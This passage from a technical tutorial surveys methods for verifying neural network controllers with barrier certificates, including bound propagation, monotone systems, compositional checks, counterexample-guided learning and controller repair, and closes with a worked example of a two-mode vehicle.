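| 2 | 2 layers of 64 | 102 | 32 | over 3 hours |
| 3 | 2 layers of 64 | 6,545 | 11,749 | over 6 hours |
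| 6 | 3 layers of 16 | 32,937 | 1,763 | – |
| 6 | 3 layers of 32 | 207,405 | 13,906 | – |
| 8 | 1 layer of 16 | 37 | 35 | over 3 hours |

With two layers of 64 neurons, going from a two-variable system to a three-variable one increased the number of pieces 64-fold and the time 370-fold. The systems differ in other ways, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that dimension matters most. In nearly every case, listing the pieces took far longer than checking them.

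These proofs show that a control barrier function is valid, meaning that at every boundary state some permitted command keeps the system inside the region. They don't show that a particular network issues that command. One certificate for the obstacle-avoiding aircraft passed the exact check, but dReal found a boundary state at which the aircraft's nominal controller steered out of the region. To use such a certificate, an engineer must either add a component that corrects the controller's commands or repeat the check with the controller's formula in place of the free choice of command. If the controller is also a ReLU network, its pieces subdivide those of the certificate, so there are more pieces to check.

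### Bound propagation with splitting

Exact methods slow down because they track every piece. Bound propagation instead works through the network layer by layer to compute an upper bound on the violation over a whole box of states. If the bound is zero or less, every state in the box passes. The bound is looser than an exact answer, and the method tightens it only where necessary.

Consider the exponential condition for the stopping region with k = 1. The violation is v(1 − b/5) + v²/10 − d, where b is the braking the car delivers, and it must never be positive. Take the box of gaps from 30 to 60 m and closing speeds from 5 to 15 m/s. The first neuron's weighted sum lies between −1 and 12, so braking can be anything from 0 to 5. The worst combination gives a bound of 15 + 22.5 − 30 = 7.5, which proves nothing. Splitting the box helps:

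| Gap, m | Closing speed, m/s | Braking, m/s² | Bound on the violation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 60 | 5 to 15 | 0 to 5 | −7.5 | passes |
| 30 to 45 | 5 to 15 | 0.5 to 5 | 6 | split again |
| 30 to 45 | 5 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 | −11 | passes |
| 30 to 45 | 10 to 15 | exactly 5 | −7.5 | passes |

Three boxes are enough to prove the condition for the whole original box. In the last one, the network outputs full braking everywhere, so there is no uncertainty about its output.

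This procedure is called branch and bound. Each box either passes, contains a state that the bounds show to fail, or is inconclusive and needs splitting. If a condition holds with no margin at some state, boxes around that state may stay inconclusive however small they get.

A neural certificate makes the calculation harder because its rate of change is a product of two uncertain quantities, the gradient of B and the velocity of the state. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) bounds each quantity between linear functions of the state, then bounds products using McCormick relaxation. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) is never negative, so pq is at least p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀. With p₀ and q₀ fixed, this lower bound is linear in p and q.

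Instead of boxes, Vertovec and colleagues use triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, and split each along its longest edge. A graphics card processes many at once. They tested certificates with tanh neurons on six benchmarks and gave dReal the same networks where it applied:

| Neurons in each layer | Regions examined | Bound propagation, s | dReal, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 | 635 |
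| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 | – |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 | – |

Bound propagation verified all six networks on a graphics card with only 6 GB of memory. On the two that dReal also finished, it was over 300 times as fast. The four networks with two layers of 64 neurons took from 1.7 to 2,147 s, so network size alone doesn't predict the running time well. The number of regions depends on the dynamics, the dimension and how closely the candidate satisfies its conditions. Most splitting happened where B or the violation was close to zero. Like the exact checks of ReLU certificates, these results prove that a safe command exists.

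### Monotone systems

All the methods so far need much more computation as the number of state variables grows. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) presents a method that avoids much of this computation when the system is monotone and the unsafe set is upper-closed. A system that moves in steps is monotone if raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. Some traffic models are monotone because, in them, more cars on one stretch of road never lead to fewer cars elsewhere. An unsafe set is upper-closed if raising any variable of an unsafe state gives another unsafe state. For example, the set of states with density above 40 on at least one stretch is upper-closed.

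Alavi and colleagues prove that such a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone certificate B. They then check the step condition one box at a time, using only the box's lowest and highest corners. Suppose the region is the set of states where B(x) ≤ δ. For each box, the verifier confirms that if the lowest corner is in the region, the successor of the highest corner is too. This covers every state x in the box. If x is in the region, so is the lowest corner, because B is no larger there. The successor of the highest corner is then in the region, and so is the successor of x, because it lies below that point and B is monotone.

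In an experiment on population models, the monotone method's running time rose only from 5.2 s with two variables to 10.1 s with 100, and its number of simulator queries rose from 9 to 107. A counterexample-guided loop and a method based on dense sampling both succeeded with two variables and failed with three or more. The monotone method also certified a traffic network with 1,000 variables in 542 s and a network of 9,000 oscillators in 396 s. Alavi and colleagues prove that the number of queries grows linearly with dimension, provided the number of boxes does not grow with it. For the traffic network, they kept the number of boxes down by following the system for 50,000 steps at a time instead of one.

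These are by far the largest systems in this section, but few vehicle controllers meet the monotonicity requirement, and the cruise controller does not. Of two cars closing at the same speed, the nearer one may brake harder and be the slower one a moment later, which breaks the order. Reversing the sign of either variable doesn't restore it. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. However, such an embedding usually tracks an upper and a lower bound for each variable, so it can lose the stabilizing effect of the controller, as a crude reachability tool does. The method also assumes monotonicity, and if that assumption is wrong, the proof is invalid.

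### Checking the network and the plant separately

A large controller creates a practical problem, because the tools that handle large networks accept only simple plants, while SMT solvers accept complicated plants but only small networks. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, divide the step condition so that each tool does the part it is good at. They insert an intermediate statement, called a bridge, between the network and the plant:

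- If the state is in the region and the network computes the command, the bridge holds.
- If the bridge holds and the plant moves one step, the next state is in the region.

Together these imply the original condition. The bridge must link the controller's commands to the states in which it issues them. "Braking is between 0 and 5" is true of the cruise controller everywhere, but it doesn't rule out coasting at the edge of the region. A statement like "if the gap is 30 to 45 m and the closing speed is 10 to 15 m/s, braking is exactly 5" is far more useful, and bound propagation produces it automatically.

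The algorithm starts with the whole candidate as one box. Bound propagation computes the range of the network's commands over the box. Z3 receives this range instead of the network's formula, and checks whether every command in it keeps every state of the box inside the candidate. If so, the box needs no further checking. If every combination of a state in the box and a command in the range leaves the candidate, the candidate is refuted. Otherwise the algorithm halves the box along each dimension and repeats the check on each smaller box.

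Zhou and Tripakis tested this on an object moving through a square maze, with two state variables and two-layer controllers. In the noisy version, an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1 scales each movement. For comparison, they gave Z3 the undivided condition with a one-hour limit. Times are in seconds.

| Neurons | Undivided, no noise | Divided, no noise | Undivided, noisy | Divided, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
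| 2 × 32 | 52 | 0.7 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 2 × 48 | 410 | 0.5 | 3,002 | 0.4 |
| 2 × 56 | 1,204 | 0.4 | timeout | 0.5 |
| 2 × 128 | timeout | 2.2 | timeout | 1.4 |
| 2 × 1,024 | timeout | 1.9 | timeout | 5.2 |

The undivided check timed out on every network larger than 2 × 56. The divided check settled every case within six seconds. It proved that the candidate was invariant in every case except the 2 × 128 network without noise, where it proved that the candidate was not invariant.

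The largest network tested without noise needed only 38 splits, fewer than a network half its size needed, so here too the difficulty did not rise steadily with the number of neurons. The number of state variables is more likely to be the obstacle. With two state variables, each split produces four boxes, but with six it would produce 64, and the experiments include no system with more than two.

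VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, makes a similar division but takes the intermediate statement from a proof about the plant. This proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that mix computation with differential equations. The method has four steps:

1. Describe a control envelope, which is a rule that lists the permitted commands in each state without choosing among them.
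2. Prove in the logic that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe for unlimited time. The proof includes an invariant region.
3. Derive a formula that relates the current state to the permitted commands. An existing technique called ModelPlex does this automatically.
4. Use a network verifier to prove that in every state of the invariant region, the network's command satisfies the formula.

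For cruise control with commands every tenth of a second, the envelope could permit any braking b that leaves the car enough room to stop after the next step:

d − 0.1v + 0.005b ≥ (v − 0.1b)²/10

The left side of the inequality is the next gap, and the right side is the next stopping distance. Full braking satisfies the inequality everywhere in the stopping region, and the two-neuron network satisfies it at every closing speed from 0 to 20 m/s. The network verifier needs to check only this inequality because the proof in the logic already covers time and motion.

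To apply the safety proof to a concrete network, Teuber and colleagues represent the network as a program in the same logic. They prove that if the network passes the fourth step, the envelope permits everything this program can do, so the envelope's guarantee applies to the network. An engineer can therefore retrain the network and repeat only the fourth step. If the network fails, the verifier returns a state in which the network's command falls outside the envelope. That command isn't necessarily dangerous, because an envelope may exclude some safe commands.

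The inequality above contains squares, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues built a second tool, Mosaic, to handle nonlinear constraints. It replaces them with linear approximations, passes the simpler queries to an ordinary network verifier, and uses exact reasoning only in regions where the approximation shows a possible violation. For ReLU networks and polynomial constraints, Mosaic is complete, so with enough time it either proves the property or finds a real violation. It can also list all the regions where the network violates the property, which is useful for retraining.

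### Which check to run first

Most candidates in a run are wrong, and one counterexample is enough to reject a candidate. A gradient attack is a fast way to search for a counterexample. It starts from many points on the candidate's boundary and moves each one along the boundary in the direction that increases the violation.

Suppose the candidate is "gap at least 2v" for the cruise controller with continuous commands. On the edge of this region, the violation is v − 2b. At 8 m/s the car brakes fully, so the violation is −2 and the state passes. But the violation rises by 1 for each metre per second of added speed, so the attack moves to higher speeds. It finds the first failures just above 10 m/s and stops at 20 m/s, where the violation is 10. Evaluating the network at that state confirms the counterexample without a solver.

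An attack can miss a violation because its gradients vanish where the command is constant and the violation is flat, or because the violation lies in a small piece of the state space that contains none of the starting points. A sound check is therefore still needed, but it is worth running only after the attack finds nothing. Suppose a sound check takes 380 s, as it did for some of the networks of Tuncali and colleagues, and the learner proposes five bad candidates before a good one. Six sound checks take 38 minutes. If a one-second attack catches four of the bad candidates, only two sound checks are needed and the total falls to about 13 minutes.

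A sensible order for each candidate is therefore:

1. Run the gradient attack on all conditions.
2. Prove the conditions on the initial and unsafe sets. These involve neither the plant nor the controller, so they are usually quick.
3. Run bound propagation with splitting on the flow, step and jump conditions, with a limit on the number of boxes.
4. Pass only the boxes that remain undecided to an exact or delta-complete solver.

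For a polynomial system, a sum-of-squares program can replace the third step.

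## Responding to a counterexample

When the verifier rejects a candidate, the fault may lie with the candidate or with the controller. Improving the candidate requires another round of learning, while changing the controller requires retraining or repair and makes some of the stored examples invalid, and the new controller may perform worse. It therefore makes sense to change the controller only when a counterexample leads to a real violation.

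### Deciding what is at fault

The cheapest checks come first:

1. Evaluate the broken condition at the returned state. Some solvers return states at which the condition only nearly fails, and these are not counterexamples.
2. If the state is unsafe, the candidate was wrong to include it. Store it as a negative example.
3. Otherwise, simulate forward from the state until the system enters the unsafe set or settles.
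4. If the simulation ends in the unsafe set, look for a path from the initial set to the state. An initial state needs no search.

| Simulation from the state | Path from the initial set | At fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the unsafe set | Found | Controller | Repair or retrain it |
| Enters the unsafe set | Ruled out or not found | Candidate | Label the state and its successors negative |
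| Stays safe | Already known | Candidate | Label the state and its successors positive |
| Stays safe | Not known | Candidate | Store each step as an implication |

The earlier counterexample has a gap of 11 m and a closing speed of 15 m/s. The car needs 22.5 m to stop, so the simulation ends in a crash. We can run the closed loop backward to find out whether the car could reach this state. If the network updates its command continuously, each state has only one possible past. One second earlier the car was at 28.5 m and 20 m/s, and before that it was closing even faster, because this controller only brakes. The initial set contains no gaps below 60 m and no speeds above 20 m/s, so the car can't reach this state from the initial set, and the counterexample shows a fault only in the candidate.

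Suppose the verifier checks the stopping region for the badly trained network, whose weight of 0.5 makes it brake late. It can return the state at 40 m and 20 m/s, where the car coasts across the region's edge. Simulating forward from this state leads to a crash 2.7 s later. Simulating backward shows the car coasting at the same speed, so just over a second earlier it was more than 60 m away and inside the initial set. The car can therefore crash from an initial state, which means the controller is at fault and no candidate region can succeed.

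Simulating backward from a state is harder when the controller issues commands at intervals or disturbances act on the plant, because many different trajectories may lead to that state. A falsifier can instead search for a path from the initial set by steering simulations towards the state. If it finds none, the state may still be reachable. The negative label is correct either way, and a later simulation that reaches the state from the initial set will show that the controller is faulty.

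### Turning one state into a constraint

Suppose the learner uses the template "gap at least cv²" for the original cruise controller, with one unknown coefficient c between 0 and 1. It tries the middle of the remaining range each time:

- c = 0.5. At 20 m/s the region requires a gap of 200 m, so it excludes the initial state at 60 m. That state must be inside, which means 400c ≤ 60, so c is at most 0.15.
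- c = 0.075. The car leaves the region at 30 m and 20 m/s, and a simulation from there ends in a crash. That state must be outside, which means 400c > 30, so c is above 0.075.
- c = 0.1125. The verifier finds no failing state.

Both constraints are linear in c, even though the region's edge is curved. Constraints like these are linear in c for any template of the form B(x) = c₁g₁(x) + … + cᵣgᵣ(x), where the g's are fixed functions such as v² or d. The polynomials fitted earlier by linear programming have this form. Each candidate is a point (c₁, …, cᵣ) in r-dimensional space, and each constraint keeps only the points on one side of a hyperplane.

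An implication is harder to handle because it requires the first state to be outside the region or the second to be inside, and the coefficients that satisfy an "or" generally don't form a convex set. Simulation often removes the problem by labelling one of the states, as it did for the state at 30 m. Otherwise the learner can use the stricter step condition, B(F(x)) ≤ (1 − γ)B(x), which is linear in the coefficients for a fixed γ.

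Adding one state at a time can be slow. The state at 30 m lies on the edge of the candidate it refutes, so it rules out only values of c up to the current one. A learner that always picked the smallest permitted value, to three decimal places, would need about 100 rounds to get from 0 to 0.1.

The loop can strengthen such a cut by moving the counterexample before storing it. At 20 m/s, the car crashes from 30 m and stops in time from 60 m. Four more simulations, from 45, 37.5, 41.25 and 39.4 m, show that it still crashes from 39.4 m. Storing that state gives c > 0.098, close to the true limit of 0.1.

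A constraint can also cover a whole linear piece of the controller. In the box of states with gaps of 30 to 45 m and closing speeds of 10 to 15 m/s, the cruise controller always brakes fully, so the next state is a linear function of the current one. If B is also linear in the gap and the speed, the stricter step condition is hardest to meet at one of the box's four corners, so four inequalities, one per corner, enforce it at every state in the box.

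For neural certificates, the loop can add a batch of states around the counterexample, as Peruffo and colleagues did. If the violation at the counterexample has size δ and changes by at most L per unit of distance, every state closer than δ/L fails too. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) adds nearby points so that training smooths out the neighbourhood instead of overfitting to one state.

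### When the loop must stop

With one coefficient, each refuted candidate at the middle of the remaining range halves that range, so ten shrink it about a thousandfold. With several coefficients, the remaining candidates form a polyhedron. The loop makes similar progress if each candidate lies near the centre of the polyhedron, because any flat cut through the centre removes a substantial share of the volume. Solving a linear program tends to give a corner, where a cut may remove almost nothing.

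*Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2018) uses this to bound the number of rounds. It learns a Lyapunov function, which can bound a region like the generator function of Tuncali and colleagues, but must be positive and decrease everywhere except at the resting point. At each counterexample, an existing controller supplies a command, and the learner requires the function to be positive there and to decrease under that command. Both requirements are linear in the function's coefficients. For a finished neural controller, the network itself can supply the command.

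Their learner proposes the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the polyhedron. By a 1988 theorem that they cite, a cut through this point leaves at most a share 1 − 1/r of the volume, where r is the number of coefficients. (This formula needs at least three coefficients. With two, a line through the centre of a triangle can leave 5/9 of its area, which is more than half.)

The bound follows in three lines. If the coefficients start between −Δ and Δ, the initial volume is (2Δ)ʳ. After k refuted candidates, at most (1 − 1/r)ᵏ(2Δ)ʳ remains. If the loop gives up once the volume falls below (2δ)ʳ, for some small δ, it stops after at most

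k = r ln(Δ/δ) / −ln(1 − 1/r)

rounds, which grows roughly with the square of r. A second bound follows the volume of the ellipsoid, which shrinks to at most 8/9 of its previous value each round, however many coefficients there are. The loop then gives up when the ellipsoid is smaller than a ball of radius δ, after at most r ln(Δ/δ) / ln(9/8) rounds. With coefficients between −10 and 10 and δ = 0.01, the two bounds are:

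| Template | Coefficients | Rounds, polyhedron bound | Rounds, ellipsoid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, two variables | 3 | 52 | 176 |
| Quadratic, four variables | 10 | 656 | 587 |
| Quadratic, six variables | 21 | 2,974 | 1,232 |
| Degree four, six variables | 210 | about 304,000 | 12,317 |

If each call to the verifier takes one minute, 1,232 rounds take about 20 hours and 12,317 take more than eight days. If the loop reaches the ellipsoid limit without success, the template contains no function that fits the existing controller's commands and would still fit them after any change of size δ in the function's coefficients. The template may still contain a function that fits but would stop fitting after some change of that size.

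Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, prove a bound on the number of verifier calls for ReLU controllers and discrete-time plants that are affine in each mode. The learner proposes the analytic centre, roughly the point with the largest product of distances to all the constraints. The verifier solves a mixed-integer program to find the state with the largest violation. If the valid coefficients include a ball of radius ε, the loop needs at most on the order of n³/ε² verifier calls, where n is the number of state variables.

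Their proof tracks the sum of the negative logarithms of the distances from the centre to the constraints, instead of relying on a fixed shrink factor. After k rounds this sum is at most about k ln(1/ε), because the middle of the valid ball is at least ε away from every cut. It is also at least about (k/2) ln(k/n³), up to a constant factor. The lower bound exceeds the upper bound at around k = n³/ε², so the loop must have stopped by then.

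For two state variables and ε = 0.1, this bound is 800 calls, up to a constant factor. The experiments needed far fewer. With a quadratic function, the loop took 10 rounds and about 10 s of solver time on a linear system and on a two-mode pendulum that can touch an elastic wall. With functions that also depend on the next state, it took 5 rounds and 51 s on the linear system and 9 rounds and 124 s on the pendulum, and proved larger regions. If no valid function exists, the bound doesn't apply, and the loop ends only if the counterexamples happen to eliminate every candidate.

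These bounds don't cover neural certificates, because the weights in different layers multiply each other. A counterexample no longer gives a flat cut, and the valid weights need not form a convex set. For example, swapping the two neurons in max(0, v) − max(0, d) gives the same function with a different list of weights. Averaging the two lists gives both neurons the same input and an output weight of zero, so the average of two valid certificates can be a useless network that outputs zero everywhere. Training can also undo an earlier fix or fail to find weights that fit the examples. An engineer can recover the bounds by freezing every layer except the last, since the output is linear in the last layer's weights, but this makes the template much smaller.

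### Retraining a faulty controller

If the controller is at fault, the simplest response is to retrain it on the failures. This works for any kind of network, but it can change commands everywhere and introduce new failures. It also invalidates every stored step that starts from a state where the command changed, along with the labels that depend on that step, though the initial and unsafe states keep their labels. A smaller change to the controller therefore preserves more of the stored steps and labels.

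Kresse and colleagues retrained a cruise controller for another 200,000 steps, with a reward based on the smallest gap so far in the trip. In all five runs, the controller still crashed in some simulations that started close to the losing set. They also cite a 2023 result that fine-tuning on counterexamples is not guaranteed to terminate.

### Training the controller and certificate together

Deciding what is at fault matters less with joint training, because each counterexample can change both networks. Mandal and colleagues applied joint training to a 12 kg spacecraft that has to dock with another in two dimensions. Its thrusters deliver up to 1 N along each axis. The speed limit rises with distance, from 0.2 m/s at the target to about 0.22 m/s at 10 m.

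Ordinary reinforcement learning easily produced controllers that docked, but they did not always obey the speed limit. In 4,000 simulations of a network with two layers of 32 neurons, every trajectory docked but only 5% were safe. A network with two layers of 64 was safe in every simulation, but one with two layers of 200 was safe in only 92%, so larger networks were not reliably safer.

The certificate is a function V that proves both safety and arrival. It has three conditions:

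- V is at most 1 at every initial state.
- From any state outside the docking zone with V at most 1, V falls by at least 0.0000001 in the next step.
- V is at least 1.00001 at every unsafe state.

The spacecraft can't become unsafe, because V would have to rise above 1. V has a lower bound, so it can't fall forever, and the spacecraft must eventually dock. The certificate doesn't give a useful deadline, though, since its conditions allow ten million steps for V to fall by 1. In simulations, the spacecraft docked in 50 to 59 steps on average for all but the two smallest networks.

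Training this certificate directly rarely worked. Mandal and colleagues made training easier by fixing V at −10 in the docking zone and 1.2 in the unsafe set, which they call filtering. The network then has to learn V only for the remaining states. Filtering also makes the third condition hold automatically, so the verifier only has to check the first two.

The controller had two layers of 20 neurons and the certificate had two layers of 30. In each round, the program trained both networks until the loss was zero, then used Marabou, an exact verifier for ReLU networks, to look for counterexamples. After the first round, it used a learning rate 50 times smaller to avoid overfitting to the new points. For each starting region, Mandal and colleagues ran five trials with a 12-hour limit.

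Without filtering, only one trial succeeded, and that was for starts up to 1 m from the target along each axis. With filtering, all five trials succeeded for starts up to 2 m away, taking two hours on average, and some succeeded for starts up to 3 m away. None succeeded for 4 or 5 m.

To cover more distant starting points, Mandal and colleagues trained a chain of controllers, each with its own certificate. The first controller handles starting points near the target. The second handles points further out and is trained to reach the region that the first certificate covers, where the first controller takes over. A chain of five covered starting points up to 11 m away and took a little over 5.7 hours. The region it covered has 13 times the area of the largest one that a single filtered certificate covered. The engineer still has to choose the intermediate regions, and the result is a set of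 five controllers with a switching rule instead of one network.

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), a companion paper on the same docking task, reports that reachability analysis gave no formal guarantee. But k-induction, which checks several consecutive steps instead of one, proved that the spacecraft docks, helped by training designed to make verification easier.

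### Repairing only the commands that cause the violation

The network may issue the command that causes a crash long before the crash happens. For the badly trained cruise controller, the last chance to avoid the crash comes 2.7 s before impact, which is about 27 commands earlier if the network issues ten per second, so changing only the last few commands would not prevent it.

ReachECO, the repair procedure of Kresse and colleagues, works out how far back to intervene. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and issue one fixed command in each. Gradient descent can train such controllers, and the ones in this study compile exactly into logic circuits. The procedure has five steps:

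1. **Work forward.** Starting from the initial set, compute boxes that enclose every state at the next reading and every state in between. Each box lies in a single cell, so there is only one possible command and no need to bound a network's output. Split the new boxes at cell borders and merge those that fall in the same cell.
2. **Check each alarm.** If a box can reach the unsafe set, recompute it from its predecessors without merging. If the alarm disappears, merging caused it, and the analysis continues without merging at that point.
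3. **Search backward.** If the alarm remains, try other commands in the failing box. If none of them works, go back one step and look for a command that allows two safe steps, then three, and so on. Every box that a command leads to must have a safe command of its own.
4. **Combine the repairs.** Find one command for each cell that satisfies all the searches so far.
5. **Patch and resume.** Change those cells and restart the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

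The fourth step is necessary because separate repairs can conflict. One search might require braking in a cell where another requires coasting, and the controller can issue only one command there. Each search therefore stores all the safe options it found, and a constraint solver looks for a compatible choice, preferring commands close to the original ones. If none exists, ReachECO moves conflicting searches one step further back, where they may involve different cells. It returns "unknown" if it can't resolve a conflict among searches that already start at time zero, or if it finds no safe option for an initial box.

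During the backward search, ReachECO also collects boxes from which every allowed command leads to an unavoidable violation. Later forward passes flag a trajectory when it enters one of these boxes, long before the crash, so the new backward searches are shorter. On a small version of cruise control, collecting these boxes cut the average running time from 163 to 29 s. Supplying the exact losing set at the start cut it to 3 s.

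### What ReachECO guarantees

The soundness proof depends only on the forward analysis, so a mistake in the backward search can waste time but can't produce a false proof. When ReachECO returns a controller, the enclosures have covered every possible trajectory and avoided the unsafe set at every step, so the controller is safe up to the chosen horizon. If the enclosures stop growing, the guarantee has no time limit.

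The termination proof, like the cutting-plane bounds, is based on how much of the search space is left. There are finitely many cells and commands, so there are finitely many controllers. Each repair adds a constraint that the current controller violates, so the set of permitted controllers shrinks. ReachECO may drop a constraint to resolve a conflict, but only in exchange for a new one that starts at time zero, and it never drops constraints that start at time zero. The proof also requires the constraint solver to find a compatible choice whenever one exists.

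Unlike the cutting-plane bounds, this proof gives no useful estimate of the running time. The cruise controllers have about 6,700 cells, each with 12 possible commands, so there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible controllers.

Kresse and colleagues also prove that an exhaustive search finds a repair whenever some controller on the same cells would pass the forward analysis. They call such a search "largely aspirational" because there may be too many commands to try. In practice, a result of "unknown" can mean that no repair exists, that the search was too narrow, or that the enclosures were too loose.

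### Results on cruise control, docking and a car

For cruise control, Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers, which crashed in 12% to 33% of simulations. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for unlimited time from an initial set that covers about 96% of the corresponding safe states. The mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The cruise control model allows relative accelerations of up to 100 m/s², so its cars can stop in a much shorter distance than real ones.

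The table compares ReachECO with other repair methods on this task. "Cells" means a controller with one command per cell. Times include verification where it succeeded.

| Method | Controller | Losing set supplied | Time, s | States with a changed command | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Cells | Yes | 2 | 8% | Yes |
| ReachECO | Cells | No | 19 | 13% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on failures | Cells | Yes | 25 | 97% | Yes |
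| Fine-tuning on failures | ReLU | Yes | 1,760 | 48% | Yes |
| Local patch network | ReLU | Yes | 88 | 1% | No |
| Continued training on the smallest gap | ReLU | No | 47 | 41% | No |

Fine-tuning led to proofs, but it changed far more of the controller. The local patch network changed the controller the least, partly because the ReLU controller was safer to begin with. The patched network has no proof because the verifier couldn't handle its structure, so an engineer should check that the verifier supports a patch before building it.

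The docking experiment used the same plant and docking zone as Mandal and colleagues, but the spacecraft started 70 to 120 m away along each axis. The forward analysis took more than 850 steps, and ReachECO proved that all three controllers dock safely, two of them after repairs. One of the repaired controllers had been safe in every simulation but needed changes in five cells. The other was safe in only 76% of simulations from the initial set, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The runs took between 15 minutes and just over an hour. To keep the search small, ReachECO tried only the commands of a simple backup controller that steers towards the dock at 0.15 m/s.

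In the third task, a car has to steer around two obstacles. The original controller was safe in 1,000 simulations, but the forward analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 s, and the new controller passed. Simulated trips almost never visit some of the changed cells. Kresse and colleagues note that these cells may contain rare failures that the simulations missed, or that the original commands were harmless and the enclosures too loose to prove it. ReachECO can therefore change a safe controller just to make its safety provable, which may be acceptable when the change is this small.

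All three tasks have only two to four state variables, and the backward search takes a lot of computation when it has to go back many steps. ReachECO also can't repair an ordinary ReLU network directly, because such a network's command varies within each linear piece.

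## A complete run on a vehicle with two modes

This section runs the loop on a made-up vehicle that is simple enough to check by hand. The vehicle moves along a straight track. Its state consists of its position p, measured from a target point, and its velocity v. At each step, the network issues a command u, and the state changes as follows:

- p′ = p + v
- v′ = v + u

The network computes z = −0.5p − 1.5v and outputs u = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1. Its two neurons have four on-off combinations, but the second neuron can't be on while the first is off, so the network has three linear pieces:

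- If z is below −1, u = −1.
- If z is between −1 and 1, u = z.
- If z is above 1, u = 1.

The network outputs z clipped to the range from −1 to 1. The vehicle also has a degraded mode, which may begin at any step. In this mode, a worn actuator clips u to the range from −0.5 to 0.5. *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control* (2021), a survey, lists reduced torque and steering ranges among the ways vehicle actuators degrade.

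A state is unsafe if |p| is above 1. Initially, |p| and |v| are at most 0.3. The velocity stays constant during a step, so the vehicle moves straight from one position to the next. If both positions are safe, so is the path between them.

The plant is a simplified double integrator, a common test problem for neural controllers. *Reach-SDP* (2020) used a version in which the command also affects the position in the same step. Its network had hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, and its commands were also limited to between −1 and 1.

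### The first simulations

The table starts from the corner (0.3, 0.3) of the initial set because the vehicle there is already off target and moving further away. For each step, it gives the state (p, v) and the command that the actuator delivers.

| Step | Normal mode | Command | Degraded mode | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, 0.3) | −0.6 | (0.3, 0.3) | −0.5 |
| 1 | (0.6, −0.3) | 0.15 | (0.6, −0.2) | 0 |
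| 2 | (0.3, −0.15) | 0.075 | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.1 |
| 3 | (0.15, −0.075) | 0.0375 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.05 |

Neither trip gets further than 0.6 from the target, and both then settle towards it. All these states are positive examples.

In a normal trip, the position halves at every step after the first. Whenever the command is not clipped, v′ = v − 0.5p − 1.5v = −(p + v)/2 = −p′/2, so the next position is p′ − p′/2 = p′/2. In normal mode the command is unclipped from every initial state, since |z| is at most 0.5 × 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 there and the network clips only when |z| exceeds 1. The position therefore never exceeds 0.6, and the speed never exceeds 0.3.

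### Three candidates for normal mode

A real loop would check both modes from the start. Here the degraded mode comes later, to separate its effect from the rest.

**Candidate A** is |p| ≤ 1, the set of all safe states. The verifier returns the counterexample (1, 1). In this state z = −2, so the network outputs −1 and the vehicle moves to (2, 0), which is unsafe. The state (1, 1) is unreachable in normal mode because its speed is above 0.3, so the fault is in the candidate.

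The counterexample is an implication pair. No candidate can contain (2, 0), so the next one must exclude (1, 1). The learner could do this with a bound on v or on p + v. It uses |p + v| ≤ 1 because this removes every state whose next position, p + v, is unsafe.

**Candidate B** is the parallelogram |p| ≤ 1 and |p + v| ≤ 1. Its corner (−1, 2) is a counterexample. In this state, the vehicle is at the far left of the track and moving right at speed 2. Here z = −2.5, the network outputs −1, and the next state is (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is already a negative example, (−1, 2) becomes one too. Again, the speed is too high for the state to be reachable, so the learner adds a bound on the speed.

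**Candidate C** is |p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1 and |p + v| ≤ 1, a hexagon. To prove that it is invariant in normal mode, we cut it along the lines z = −1 and z = 1 into the network's three linear pieces. On each piece the next state is a linear function of the current one, so we only need to check that the successors of the piece's corners lie in the hexagon. Any other state in the piece is a weighted average of the corners, so its successor is the same weighted average of their successors, which also lies in the hexagon because the hexagon is convex.

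| Piece | Corner | Command | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| z at most −1 | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | (1, −0.5) |
| z at most −1 | (0, 1) | −1 | (1, 0) |
| z at most −1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | (0, 0) |
| z from −1 to 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | (1, −0.5) |
| z from −1 to 1 | (1, 0) | −0.5 | (1, −0.5) |
| z from −1 to 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | (0, 0) |

The middle piece has three more corners, which are the listed ones with the signs of p and v reversed. The third piece, where z is at least 1, is the first piece with the same signs reversed. Reversing these signs also reverses the signs of the command and the next state, so these corners need no separate calculation. Every next state in the table satisfies all three bounds, so candidate C is invariant.

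*Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) applies the same idea to linear plants in continuous time. There the verifier needs to check only the pieces that touch the boundary, making sure that the velocity at each corner does not point outward. In a discrete-time system, it must also check the interior pieces, because a single step can take a state from deep inside the region to outside it.

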